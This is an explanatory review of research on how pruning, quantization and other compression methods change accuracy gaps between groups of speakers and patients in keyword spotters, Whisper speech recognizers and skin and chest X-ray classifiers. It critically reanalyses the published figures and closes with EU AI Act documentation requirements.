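A keyword spotter is a small classifier that checks incoming sound for a short list of words, such as "stop" or the name that wakes a smart speaker. It has to run constantly, often on cheap hardware. If it works less well for women than for men, women have to repeat themselves more often.

### Keyword spotters for women and men

Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, tested how ordinary engineering choices affect this gap. They trained two small convolutional architectures, one lighter than the other, on five collections of spoken words, two in English and one each in German, French and Kinyarwanda. They sampled the sound 8,000 or 16,000 times a second and described it with either of two common sets of frequency features. This gave 17,280 networks. They then pruned some of the best to between 20% and 90%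 sparsity, using several training settings, which gave another 12,168.

They scored each network from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). With a score of $s_f$ for women, $s_m$ for men and $s$ overall, their measure of inequality is

$$\text{reliability bias} = \left|\ln\frac{s_f}{s}\right| + \left|\ln\frac{s_m}{s}\right|$$

If the overall score lies between the two groups' scores, the bias equals $|\ln(s_f/s_m)|$. A bias of 0.18 then means that one group's score is about 20% higher than the other's.

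Before pruning, the networks favoured men in German, French and one of the English collections, and women in Kinyarwanda. In the other English collection, from Google, the lighter network at the low sampling rate favoured women with one set of features and men with the other. Bias was usually higher at that rate and in the lighter network. Sampling 8,000 times a second discards all sound above 4,000 hertz, which may matter more for some voices. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that telephone codecs degrade women's speech more than men's.

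At 20% and 50% sparsity, the median change in bias was close to zero. Above 50%, bias rose and varied more between networks. At 90% sparsity and the smallest learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training), the median rise in bias was 0.18, and the median score fell by more than 0.5.

Because the bias measure is a ratio, it can rise even if both groups' scores fall by the same amount. If a network scores 0.86 for men and 0.84 for women and both scores fall by 0.5, its bias rises from 0.02 to 0.06. That is much less than a rise of 0.18, so the difference between the groups' scores probably grew too, unless the networks were very unequal to begin with.

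Bias depended on the learning rate and the network as well as on sparsity. At the same sparsity, bias rose less with a learning rate of 0.001 than with 0.00001, presumably because the network could recover more in the ten passes of training that accompanied pruning. Some networks became less biased at every level of sparsity.

Hutiri and colleagues recommend choosing the least biased network among those within 1.5% of the best score. For one design on the Google collection, this cut the bias from 0.012 to 0.0008. But the collection's test set has only about 1,500 recordings of women, so sampling error alone would produce a bias of around 0.01. They also seem to have chosen the networks by their results on the test recordings, and with 864 candidates, some would show almost no bias by luck.

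Sampling error is a bigger problem in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026), which had 47 test speakers, so none of its results are strong evidence. The study kept a Spanish wake-word detector at 145,600 parameters and changed its training. The ordinary detector had an F1 of 0.986 for men and 0.983 for women, which corresponds to roughly eight errors for men and seven for women. Blanking out random frequency bands in some training examples narrowed the gap by 40%, but the new scores correspond to about ten errors for men and six for women. The paper also reports reductions of 84% for age and 40% for accent, whereas its own F1 scores give 60% and 3%.

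### Whisper with half its weights removed

Two studies from 2026 examine speech recognizers, which transcribe speech instead of sorting it into classes. These models are also far too large for a microcontroller, so they show what compression does to groups of speakers, not what small classifiers do. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

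Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, compressed five versions of OpenAI's Whisper, with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, without further training. They removed half the weights using Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signal it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products. They measured the signals on 128 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks.

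The main test set was Fair-Speech, in which 593 people read commands for a voice assistant. Pruning the largest model raised the error rate from 9.8% to about 17.7% for Black speakers and from 3.3% to about 3.7% for Asian speakers, more than doubling the gap between the two groups. The rate for White speakers hardly changed, and no other group's rose by more than 1.5 points. Black speakers made 29% of the recordings, but their recordings accounted for more than four-fifths of the extra errors.

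With beam search, which compares several possible transcripts before choosing one, the gap grew by 86% instead of 111%. Differences between ethnic groups also remained after the researchers adjusted for background noise, though they couldn't rule out other differences in recording quality, such as echo.

The next table shows the gap between Black and Asian speakers in four of the models. The errors per minute are calculated from the published costs, and the ratio is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

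| Whisper model | Gap in errors per minute, unpruned | Gap, pruned | Rise | Relative rise | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.1 | 24.8 | 4.8 | 24% | −34% |
| Small | 11.7 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 52% | −2% |
| Medium | 7.5 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 88% | +35% |
| Large-v3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 111% | +58% |

After pruning, the gap in errors per minute grew in all four models, and by similar amounts in the three largest. Ginjala and colleagues emphasise the ratio instead, and conclude that pruning makes small models more equal and large ones less equal. In relative terms, the gap grew most in the largest model, mainly because it started out smallest there.

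Quantization, which rounded the largest model's weights to 4 bits, changed accent gaps much less than pruning did. With one rounding method, the error rate changed significantly for only one of seven accents in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, rising by 0.7 points for speakers from England. The ratio between the worst and best accents' error rates rose by about a fifth, but this figure is noisy because two of the accents have only 53 recordings each. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 also saves more storage than pruning half the weights. On ImageNet, too, quantization did less uneven damage than pruning for the same storage.

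The smallest Whisper model, the most likely of the five to run on a phone, was much more sensitive to compression. The same 4-bit recipe raised its error rate by 5.5 points for Canadian accents and 13.2 points for African ones. It also produced more runaway transcripts, which repeat phrases or are far too long. For speakers with a Kanuri accent, these rose from 3 to 20 of 66 recordings. For Yoruba accents, the share rose from 1.2% to 6.3%, only a somewhat larger increase than the rise from 1.5% to 5.8% for all the African accents in that test together.

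### From errors to minutes

Ginjala and colleagues also express the error rates as time that users lose, an idea they take from the philosophical work of Choi and Choi, who called it temporal taxation. For group $g$, the cost in seconds per minute of speech is

$$T_g = \text{WER}_g \times C \times w$$

where $w$ is the number of words spoken per minute and $C$ is the time needed to correct one error. They measured the error rates but assumed that $C$ is five seconds. On that assumption, pruning the largest model raises the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 30 seconds per minute of speech to 64. At two seconds per error, it rises from 12 to 25, and at eight, from 48 to 102.

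The relative increase of 111% is the same for any value of $C$, because $C$ cancels out. That makes it reliable, but it only restates how much the gap in error rates grew.

The formula also assumes that someone corrects every error and that each correction takes the same amount of time. Missing words account for 61% of the increase for Black speakers, and a person who finds six words missing in a row might retype the phrase in much less than 30 seconds. The test recordings are commands to a voice assistant, which people would normally repeat rather than edit. The estimates in minutes are best treated as illustrations.

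### Speech models with fewer layers

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* tests a different system, in which Whisper's encoder turns sound into numbers and a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, writes the transcript. The researchers removed whole layers from the top of the encoder, up to 10 of 32 in the largest version, and left the language model whole. After each cut they retrained only the small network that connects the two parts. These are the word error rates on Fair-Speech for the largest encoder with up to eight layers removed, in percent:

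| Speakers | No layers removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 8 removed | Rise in points | Final rate as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4 | 13.7 | 17.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Asian | 13.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 19.2 | 22.5 | 33.9 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| White | 20.6 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 31.7 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Native American | 21.5 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 33.5 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
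| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Black | 27.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| All | 21.6 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 37.6 | 16.0 | 1.7 |

Every group had lost accuracy once eight layers were removed. Black speakers lost the most in percentage points, while Native Hawaiian speakers lost the most in relative terms. The gap between the error rates for Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 points to 24.5, but the ratio between them fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92.

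The researchers give most attention to the version with two layers removed, because its overall error rate improved while the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. This is their weakest result. They trained each version only once, so the 0.9-point rise could be variation between training runs. Their significance test also treats all recordings as independent. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that researchers should average errors by speaker instead, since recordings of the same person tend to be similar.

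With about 45 recordings per speaker, a correlation of just 0.05 between the changes in error on one person's recordings would make the standard error 1.8 times as large and raise the p-value from 0.009 to about 0.09. The much larger losses from removing four or more layers are harder to explain this way.

Herron and colleagues also point out that men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than women to be Black, which makes the gender results hard to interpret. With eight layers removed, the gap between men and women grew from 3.3 points to 11.1, with men worse off. Black speakers lost about 11 points more than everyone else. Even if every Black speaker in the collection were a man, race would explain only about 7 of the 7.8 points by which the gender gap grew. But some of the loss among Black speakers may also be due to gender, since they are more often men. Comparing Black men with Black women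 would help separate the effects of race and gender.

The gap between age groups narrowed only because the oldest speakers, who started with the highest error rate, lost the least accuracy. The gap between low-income and affluent speakers grew from 5.9 points to 7.2, although the ratio of their error rates fell.

An attempt to reduce errors with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model, helped some groups more than others. Without pruning, LoRA lowered the error rate by 2.8 points for Black speakers and 2.6 for Asian speakers. With eight layers removed, it lowered the rate by 1.7 points for Black speakers and 4.3 for Asian speakers, so the gap between the two groups was wider than without LoRA. The models with LoRA also trained for twice as long, so the extra weights may not account for all of the improvement.

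On Common Voice, the researchers found no clear widening of accent gaps, which is true when the gaps are measured as ratios. In English, the ratio between Indian or South Asian accents and American ones fell from 1.42 to 1.39, but the absolute gap grew from 4.7 points to 7.0.

Even before pruning, the system had an error rate of 21.6% on Fair-Speech, compared with 6.1% for the largest Whisper model by itself, so the results may not carry over to a recognizer accurate enough for people to use.

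### Does pruning remove the weights for rarer voices?

Ginjala and colleagues suggest that Wanda removes weights that serve voices less common in Whisper's training data. In support, they note that missing words account for 61% of the rise in errors for Black speakers but only 34% for Asian speakers. They concede that this evidence isn't conclusive. A damaged model might drop words from any speech it already recognised poorly, whether or not that speech was rare in the training data.

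They didn't measure how common each group's speech is in the training data. Pacific Islanders and Native Americans are much smaller groups in the United States than Black Americans, so if rarity were the main cause, one might expect accuracy to fall at least as much for them. But their error rates rose by at most 1.5 points. Their speech may be closer to common accents, but then a group's size is a poor guide to how rare its speech is.

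The other experiments also count against the idea that the disparity comes from which weights Wanda removes. Removing the top layers of an encoder involves no choice between individual weights, yet the error rate for Black speakers again rose by the most points. Rounding to 4 bits doesn't deliberately remove any weights, yet in the smallest Whisper model it harmed recognition of African accents more than Canadian ones. Any kind of damage may add the most errors where a model is already weak, but this doesn't fit perfectly, because Native Hawaiian speakers started with the lowest error rate in the layer experiment and had the second-largest rise.

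The 128 audiobook recordings are another possible cause. Wanda scores a weight partly by the signals it receives from those recordings, so a weight that matters mainly for African American English could get a low score if few of the readers speak it. The problem would then be the dialect's rarity in a small sample that engineers can easily change, rather than its rarity in Whisper's training data. Pruning the same model again with recordings from a wider range of speakers would test this, and Ginjala and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

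### Compression that reduces measured bias

Ginjala and colleagues also found some contrary results when they tested Distil-Whisper, a family of student models trained on Whisper's transcripts. The ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's was lower for the student than for its teacher in 21 of 27 comparisons. However, the student's overall error rate was higher in all 27, and the researchers say every group did worse. If error rates of 4% and 12% rose to 5% and 14%, for example, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.8 while the gap grew from 8 to 9 percentage points.

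Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, looked for bias in the internal representations of three models that learn from unlabelled speech. For each recording, they calculated how much more its representation resembled speech with positive emotion than speech with negative emotion. If $s$ is that difference, the bias between women and men is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ for women} - \text{mean of } s \text{ for men}}{\text{standard deviation of } s}$$

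and a value above 0.8 counts as large. They measured bias by age and nationality in the same way.

Row pruning, which removes rows of weights, generally lowered the bias measure $d$ in two of the models. In wav2vec 2.0, it lowered $d$ for gender, age and nationality. In MelHuBERT, it made $d$ negative for age and nationality, so at first it reversed those associations instead of removing them. All the compression methods tended to lower the age bias, but distillation usually raised the gender bias.

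These results concern the models' associations, not how accurately they transcribe different groups. The measure may also reflect more than learned stereotypes, since MelHuBERT had higher values than the other models even before any training. The pruned models were also less useful. In wav2vec 2.0, the heaviest row pruning raised the error rate in recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from 5.7% to 17.3%. Lin and colleagues report that rate only for all speakers together, so the measured bias for a group could fall after pruning even if that group lost more accuracy than the others.

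## Medical image classifiers compressed with fairness as a goal

A medical image classifier can fail on a rare disease, on a group of patients, or on patients in that group who have the disease. In one collection of chest X-rays, 12,739 training images show infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) and only 88 show pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest). Patients also differ in age, sex and skin colour, so there can be very few images of a given disease in a given group. Fitzpatrick-17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of skin, covers 114 conditions and six skin types, which gives an average of 24 photographs for each combination of condition and skin type. A test set made from a fifth of the data would have about five.

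Researchers have mostly compared results across diseases or across groups of patients, but not both. The main chest X-ray study measured the effect of pruning only by disease, and the skin studies reported accuracy only by patient group.

### Which chest diseases a pruned network loses first

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on each of two X-ray collections, NIH (112,120 images, 20 labels) and MIMIC (257,018 images, 19 labels). An X-ray can show several diseases, so each network gives every label its own probability. The researchers then pruned the networks by setting the smallest weights to zero, in steps of 5% up to 95%. The paper describes no retraining after pruning, so the pruning probably did more damage than the usual procedure would.

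They measured performance by average precision. For each X-ray that shows a given disease, they calculated the share of true cases among all the X-rays that the network ranked at least as high for that disease, then averaged these shares. Mean average precision across all labels first fell significantly at 65% sparsity on NIH and 60% on MIMIC.

Performance generally fell earlier and further on rare diseases. The rank correlation between a label's frequency and the sparsity at which its average precision had fallen by a fifth was 0.61 on NIH and 0.93 on MIMIC. The correlation between frequency and the relative change at 95% sparsity was 0.75 on both datasets.

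Part of this comes from the measure, average precision. If a network ranks X-rays at random, its average precision for a label is about equal to the share of X-rays with that label, which is 38% for "no finding" on the NIH test set and 0.3% for hernia. If a network starts at 0.60 on both labels, pruning can cut its average precision on "no finding" by at most about 37% before the ranking is random, but can cut it by over 99% on hernia. A loss of one-fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48, would remove more than half of the network's advantage over chance on "no finding" but only a fifth of it on hernia.

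This probably matters more on MIMIC, where several labels appear on about 30% or more of the X-rays. On NIH, 16 of the 20 labels appear on less than a tenth of the test images, and the correlations are still clear, so rarity seems to predict what a pruned network loses, though perhaps less strongly than it appears from the figures. Repeating the analysis with AUC would help because its chance level is 0.5 for every label, but Holste and colleagues avoided AUC because it can be misleadingly high when a disease is rare.

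They also compared how pairs of diseases decline. If $D$ is the mean squared difference between two diseases' relative losses across all sparsities, their fitted formula for NIH is

$$D = 0.27 + 0.21f - 0.05c - 0.31fc$$

where $f$ is the difference in log frequency and $c$ is the fourth root of the overlap (the X-rays showing both diseases divided by those showing at least one). Diseases of similar frequency tend to decline together, and so do diseases that often occur together. Emphysema and pneumomediastinum differ a lot in frequency, but $D$ is only 0.18 for them, compared with the 0.58 or so that frequency alone would suggest. They overlap on only about 2% of the X-rays that show either. Perhaps the network uses some of the same features for both, although the study didn't test this. The 190 pairs come from just 20 labels, so they are weaker evidence than 190 independent observations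 would be.

To find the X-rays that pruning affects most, the researchers also ranked the 20 labels by probability for each image, before and after pruning to 90% sparsity, and picked the 5% of images whose rankings changed the most. The five rarest labels were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest. Tropeano and colleagues did not find rare topics concentrated in this way in their document collections, but their test counted changes in the predicted label, whereas a ranking can change a lot just because several very unlikely diseases change order.

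Six radiologists reviewed 240 of the X-rays, half of them from the affected group. The paper's abstract reports that they found more label errors, lower image quality and harder diagnoses in that group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The radiologists fully agreed with the labels on only 55% of the affected X-rays and 57.5% of the others. For anyone using these labels to measure accuracy, the low agreement in both groups is a bigger concern than the differences between them.

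### FairPrune

*FairPrune* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) started the work on compressing medical classifiers with the aim of making them fairer. It used Fitzpatrick-17k, grouped into light skin (types 1 to 3) and dark skin (types 4 to 6), and ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 magnified photographs of skin lesions, grouped by sex. Before pruning, the VGG-11 networks did better on dark skin than on light, and on women than on men.

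FairPrune extends Le Cun and colleagues' estimate of what it costs to delete a weight:

1. Take batches of training images from each group and calculate the curvature of the loss for every weight, separately for the worse-served group ($h_u$) and the better-served one ($h_p$).
2. Give each weight $\theta_i$ the score $\tfrac12\theta_i^2(h_{u,i} - \beta h_{p,i})$, averaged over several hundred batches.
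3. Set the lowest-scoring 5% of weights to zero on Fitzpatrick-17k, or 10% on ISIC.
4. Repeat until the network meets a fairness target, without retraining it.

This score, which *FairCompressAgent* later reused, can favour levelling down for the same reason. Levelling down is part of FairPrune's stated objective, which is to minimise the rise in the worse-served group's loss and *maximise* the rise in the better-served group's.

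The paper reports recall by group instead of overall accuracy. Ordinary pruning here means removing the same share of weights (35% on Fitzpatrick-17k, 50% on ISIC), chosen using Le Cun and colleagues' original score, which ignores groups.

| Recall | Unpruned | Ordinary pruning | FairPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 58.1% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 49.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% |
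| ISIC 2019, women | 73.3% | 73.4% | 67.4% |
| ISIC 2019, men | 68.4% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

FairPrune halved the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k and nearly closed it on ISIC, but it levelled down, with recall falling in all four groups. On both datasets, the worse-served group had slightly higher recall with ordinary pruning, so a patient in that group would have no reason to prefer the fairer network. However, FairPrune kept a higher average F1 than the two adversarial methods in the comparison, which train a network to hide the patient's group.

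Wu and colleagues also report equalized opportunity, the difference between the groups' recall for each disease. On Fitzpatrick-17k, this difference averaged 36 points before FairPrune and 33 after. Their formula adds up the differences, but the published values only make sense as averages. With 114 diseases and an 8.6-point gap in average recall, the sum would be at least 9.8, and they report 0.361.

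Much of that difference is probably noise. The test set averages about 15 photographs for each disease in each group, so even if true recall were 50% in both groups, chance would produce an average difference of about 15 points.

Kong, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, got better results by pruning a FairPrune network further. They removed the channels whose outputs best separated the two groups. In each of three rounds, they pruned 2% of the last convolutional layer and then retrained the network. On Fitzpatrick-17k, recall was 50.4% for light skin and 57.6% for dark skin. Recall for light skin, the worse-served group, was slightly higher than in the original network, though retraining may account for some of that gain. On ISIC, recall was lower than in the original network for both women and men.

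### FairLRF and the size of a pruned model

Setting 35% of a network's weights to zero with FairPrune normally saves no storage, because the zeros are scattered through the weight matrices and stored like any other number. *FairLRF* (Guo, Xia and Shi, 2025) therefore gives FairPrune a compression ratio of 1.

Their claim that it will always be 1 is slightly too strong. A file could omit the zeros by using one extra bit per weight to mark them, which would save about 32% of the storage at 35% sparsity, though not necessarily any working memory or time.

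FairLRF does make the model smaller. It replaces one large matrix of weights $W$ with two thin ones, using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength:

$$W \approx U_k S_k V_k^{\top}$$

1. Take one 4,096 × 4,096 layer of a trained VGG-11 and keep only its 64 strongest patterns. This cuts the layer from 16.8 million numbers to about 0.5 million.
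2. Score every number in $U_k$ and $V_k$ with the FairPrune formula, using training images from each group.
3. Add up the scores in each row of $U_k$ and each column of $V_k^{\top}$, and select those with the lowest totals (40% of them on Fitzpatrick-17k).
4. In the selected rows and columns, keep only the entries for the very strongest patterns (3 of the 64 on Fitzpatrick-17k) and set the rest to zero.

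The method needs no retraining. The rest of the network stays as it was, so the whole model shrinks by only about 36%.

Guo and colleagues report each group's precision, averaged over diseases, instead of its accuracy. The group-blind version below drops the same number of entries but chooses them by how active the units are.

| Fitzpatrick-17k | Precision, light skin | Precision, dark skin | Average difference in recall |
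|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 50.3% | 57.1% | 28.1 points |
| 64 patterns, nothing else dropped | 50.3% | 58.4% | 26.4 points |
| Group-blind version | 54.6% | 57.2% | 26.9 points |
| FairLRF | 59.9% | 53.9% | 21.0 points |

FairLRF raised precision by nearly 10 points for light skin and lowered it by 3 for dark skin, so precision is now lower for dark skin. The lower of the two precisions rose from 50.3% to 53.9%, slightly less than the 54.6% reached by the group-blind version. FairLRF has the smallest difference in recall between the groups, but the paper doesn't give either group's recall. The difference could have narrowed because recall rose for light skin, fell for dark skin, or fell for both.

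The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where the network classified faces as smiling or not. The difference in recall between men and women fell from 3.4 points to 3.1, and precision for men, the worse-served group, fell from 89.6% to 89.4%.

*FairCompressAgent*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, compared versions of these methods, with two passes of retraining for each compressed network. It looked for settings that lowered average precision by at most one point and did not increase the recall difference. Five of the eight low-rank settings qualified, but none of the eight for pruning alone or the eight for quantization alone did. The smallest qualifying model used 60% less storage than the original network. On test images, its recall difference was 25.6 points, compared with 26.5 for the original.

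That gain of 0.9 points is far below the 7.1 in the FairLRF paper. The settings differed, and the measure also varies a lot. The original VGG-11 in *FairCompressAgent* had a recall difference of 22.5 points on the validation photographs and 26.5 on the test photographs. Across the three papers, the recall differences of the uncompressed VGG-11s ranged from 26.5 to 36.1 points on their test sets. With this much variation, a gain of a few points from a single network is hard to interpret.

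### FairQuant

Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, round weights instead of deleting them and give each channel its own number of bits. The method has five steps:

1. Run 50 batches of training images through the trained network. For each group, multiply every weight by the slope of that group's loss and square the result, to estimate how much the group relies on that weight.
2. Average these values within each channel and rescale them so that every group has the same total.
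3. Give each channel the highest value it has for any group, so that a channel counts as important if even one group needs it.
4. Give the least important 20% of channels 2 bits per weight, the next 40% 4 bits, and the top 40% 8 bits.
5. Train the network for ten more passes with the rounding in place.

In a second version, the network learns how many bits to use for each channel (between 4 and 8 in the main results) during those ten passes. A penalty pushes the number of bits down. Both versions can also include a penalty for unequal losses between groups.

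The researchers tested four networks, grouping patients by skin type on Fitzpatrick-17k and as female, male or unknown on ISIC. Each cell below gives the overall accuracy, then the lowest accuracy of any group, in percent. The 8-bit and 4-bit columns show results for ordinary rounding, with the same number of bits throughout the network.

| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | FairQuant, fixed bits | FairQuant, learned bits |
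|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, ResNet-18 | 50.6 / 44.1 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 | 40.7 / 36.1 | 45.3 / 41.5 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, DeiT-Tiny | 53.0 / 47.0 | 53.0 / 47.0 | 45.5 / 40.2 | 54.1 / 47.9 | 51.8 / 46.0 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, TinyViT | 56.3 / 50.0 | 55.5 / 49.5 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 49.3 / 44.5 | 53.6 / 48.2 |
| ISIC, DeiT-Tiny | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.4 / 79.1 | 83.8 / 82.9 | 81.1 / 79.3 |
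| ISIC, TinyViT | 84.8 / 82.9 | 84.6 / 82.5 | 53.3 / 47.6 | 83.4 / 82.5 | 82.7 / 81.1 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 76.8 / 75.8 | 76.4 / 75.9 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 84.9 / 82.7 | 82.2 / 80.8 |

FairQuant does much better than ordinary 4-bit rounding in most rows, both overall and for the worst-served group. But the FairQuant networks also got ten passes of extra training, which the ordinary 4-bit networks did not. Extra training clearly matters, since the ISIC ResNet-50 ended up 5 to 8 points more accurate than at full precision, a gain Woergaard and Selvan also attribute to the training.

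The learned version is very close to uniform 4-bit rounding. It used an average of 4.07 bits on the Fitzpatrick-17k ResNet-18, so at most 7% of the weights could have had more than 4. Those weights may still matter, since giving extra bits to a tiny share of weights greatly improved the EfficientNet-B0 in the earlier ImageNet section. Comparing the learned version with a uniform 4-bit network trained for the same ten passes would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing bits by group.

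FairQuant's learned version did worse than plain 8-bit rounding for the worst-served group in five of the six rows of results, although according to the abstract, FairQuant improves worst-group performance over both 4-bit and 8-bit rounding. There seems to be little reason to use the learned version on a device with room for 8 bits per weight.

The fairness penalty adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the highest and lowest group loss to the training loss. When the researchers increased $\lambda$, the measured differences in error rates between groups generally shrank, most clearly at the highest settings, but overall and worst-group accuracy both dropped noticeably. They warn that the gap may narrow only because the network makes more errors in every group, which would not make it more useful. They chose a moderate $\lambda$ of 0.5.

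The formula shows why this can happen. Suppose the group with the lowest loss makes up a share $s$ of the training batch. If its loss rises by a small amount $\delta$, the average loss rises by $s\delta$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$. The total changes by

$$(s - \lambda)\,\delta$$

so whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $s$, the network can lower its training loss by getting worse on the best-served group. Even the moderate setting of 0.5 allows this if that group makes up less than half of the batch.

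A small gap helps nobody if the classifier is almost always wrong. In an extreme example from the table, the 4-bit TinyViT on Fitzpatrick-17k had a gap of only 1.9 points between skin types, compared with 12.6 at full precision, but it was right 3% of the time.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the requirement covers most medical devices that use AI, because an outside body has to assess them under the EU's device rules. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the developer intends the system to be used.

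The annex doesn't mention compression, but it requires developers to state the system's version, the forms in which they sell it, and the hardware it is meant to run on, and to include signed and dated test reports. The natural reading is that the accuracy figures must describe the product on sale, so a developer who sells a pruned network shouldn't report results for the unpruned one. But the annex doesn't explicitly require developers to test each group again after compression.

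The annex doesn't explicitly require developers to report accuracy for each class either. They have to describe the system's limitations and explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate, and an honest answer to either could mention a disease that the system usually misses. One could also argue that patients with a hernia are a "group of persons". But a developer could report only overall accuracy and accuracy by age and sex, without disclosing that the network almost never detects hernias. The annex also sets no minimum accuracy for any group and no limit on the gap between groups.

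These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. It keeps Annex IV as the minimum but lets smaller companies use a simplified form. Systems on the market before the rules start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the amended text doesn't specify whether pruning or rounding a network counts as a significant change.

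Medical devices could still face fewer requirements. The same regulation lets the European Commission limit duties where the device rules already set an equivalent standard, and a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework. Developers also have little guidance on how to measure accuracy by group. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and that standard covers quality management.
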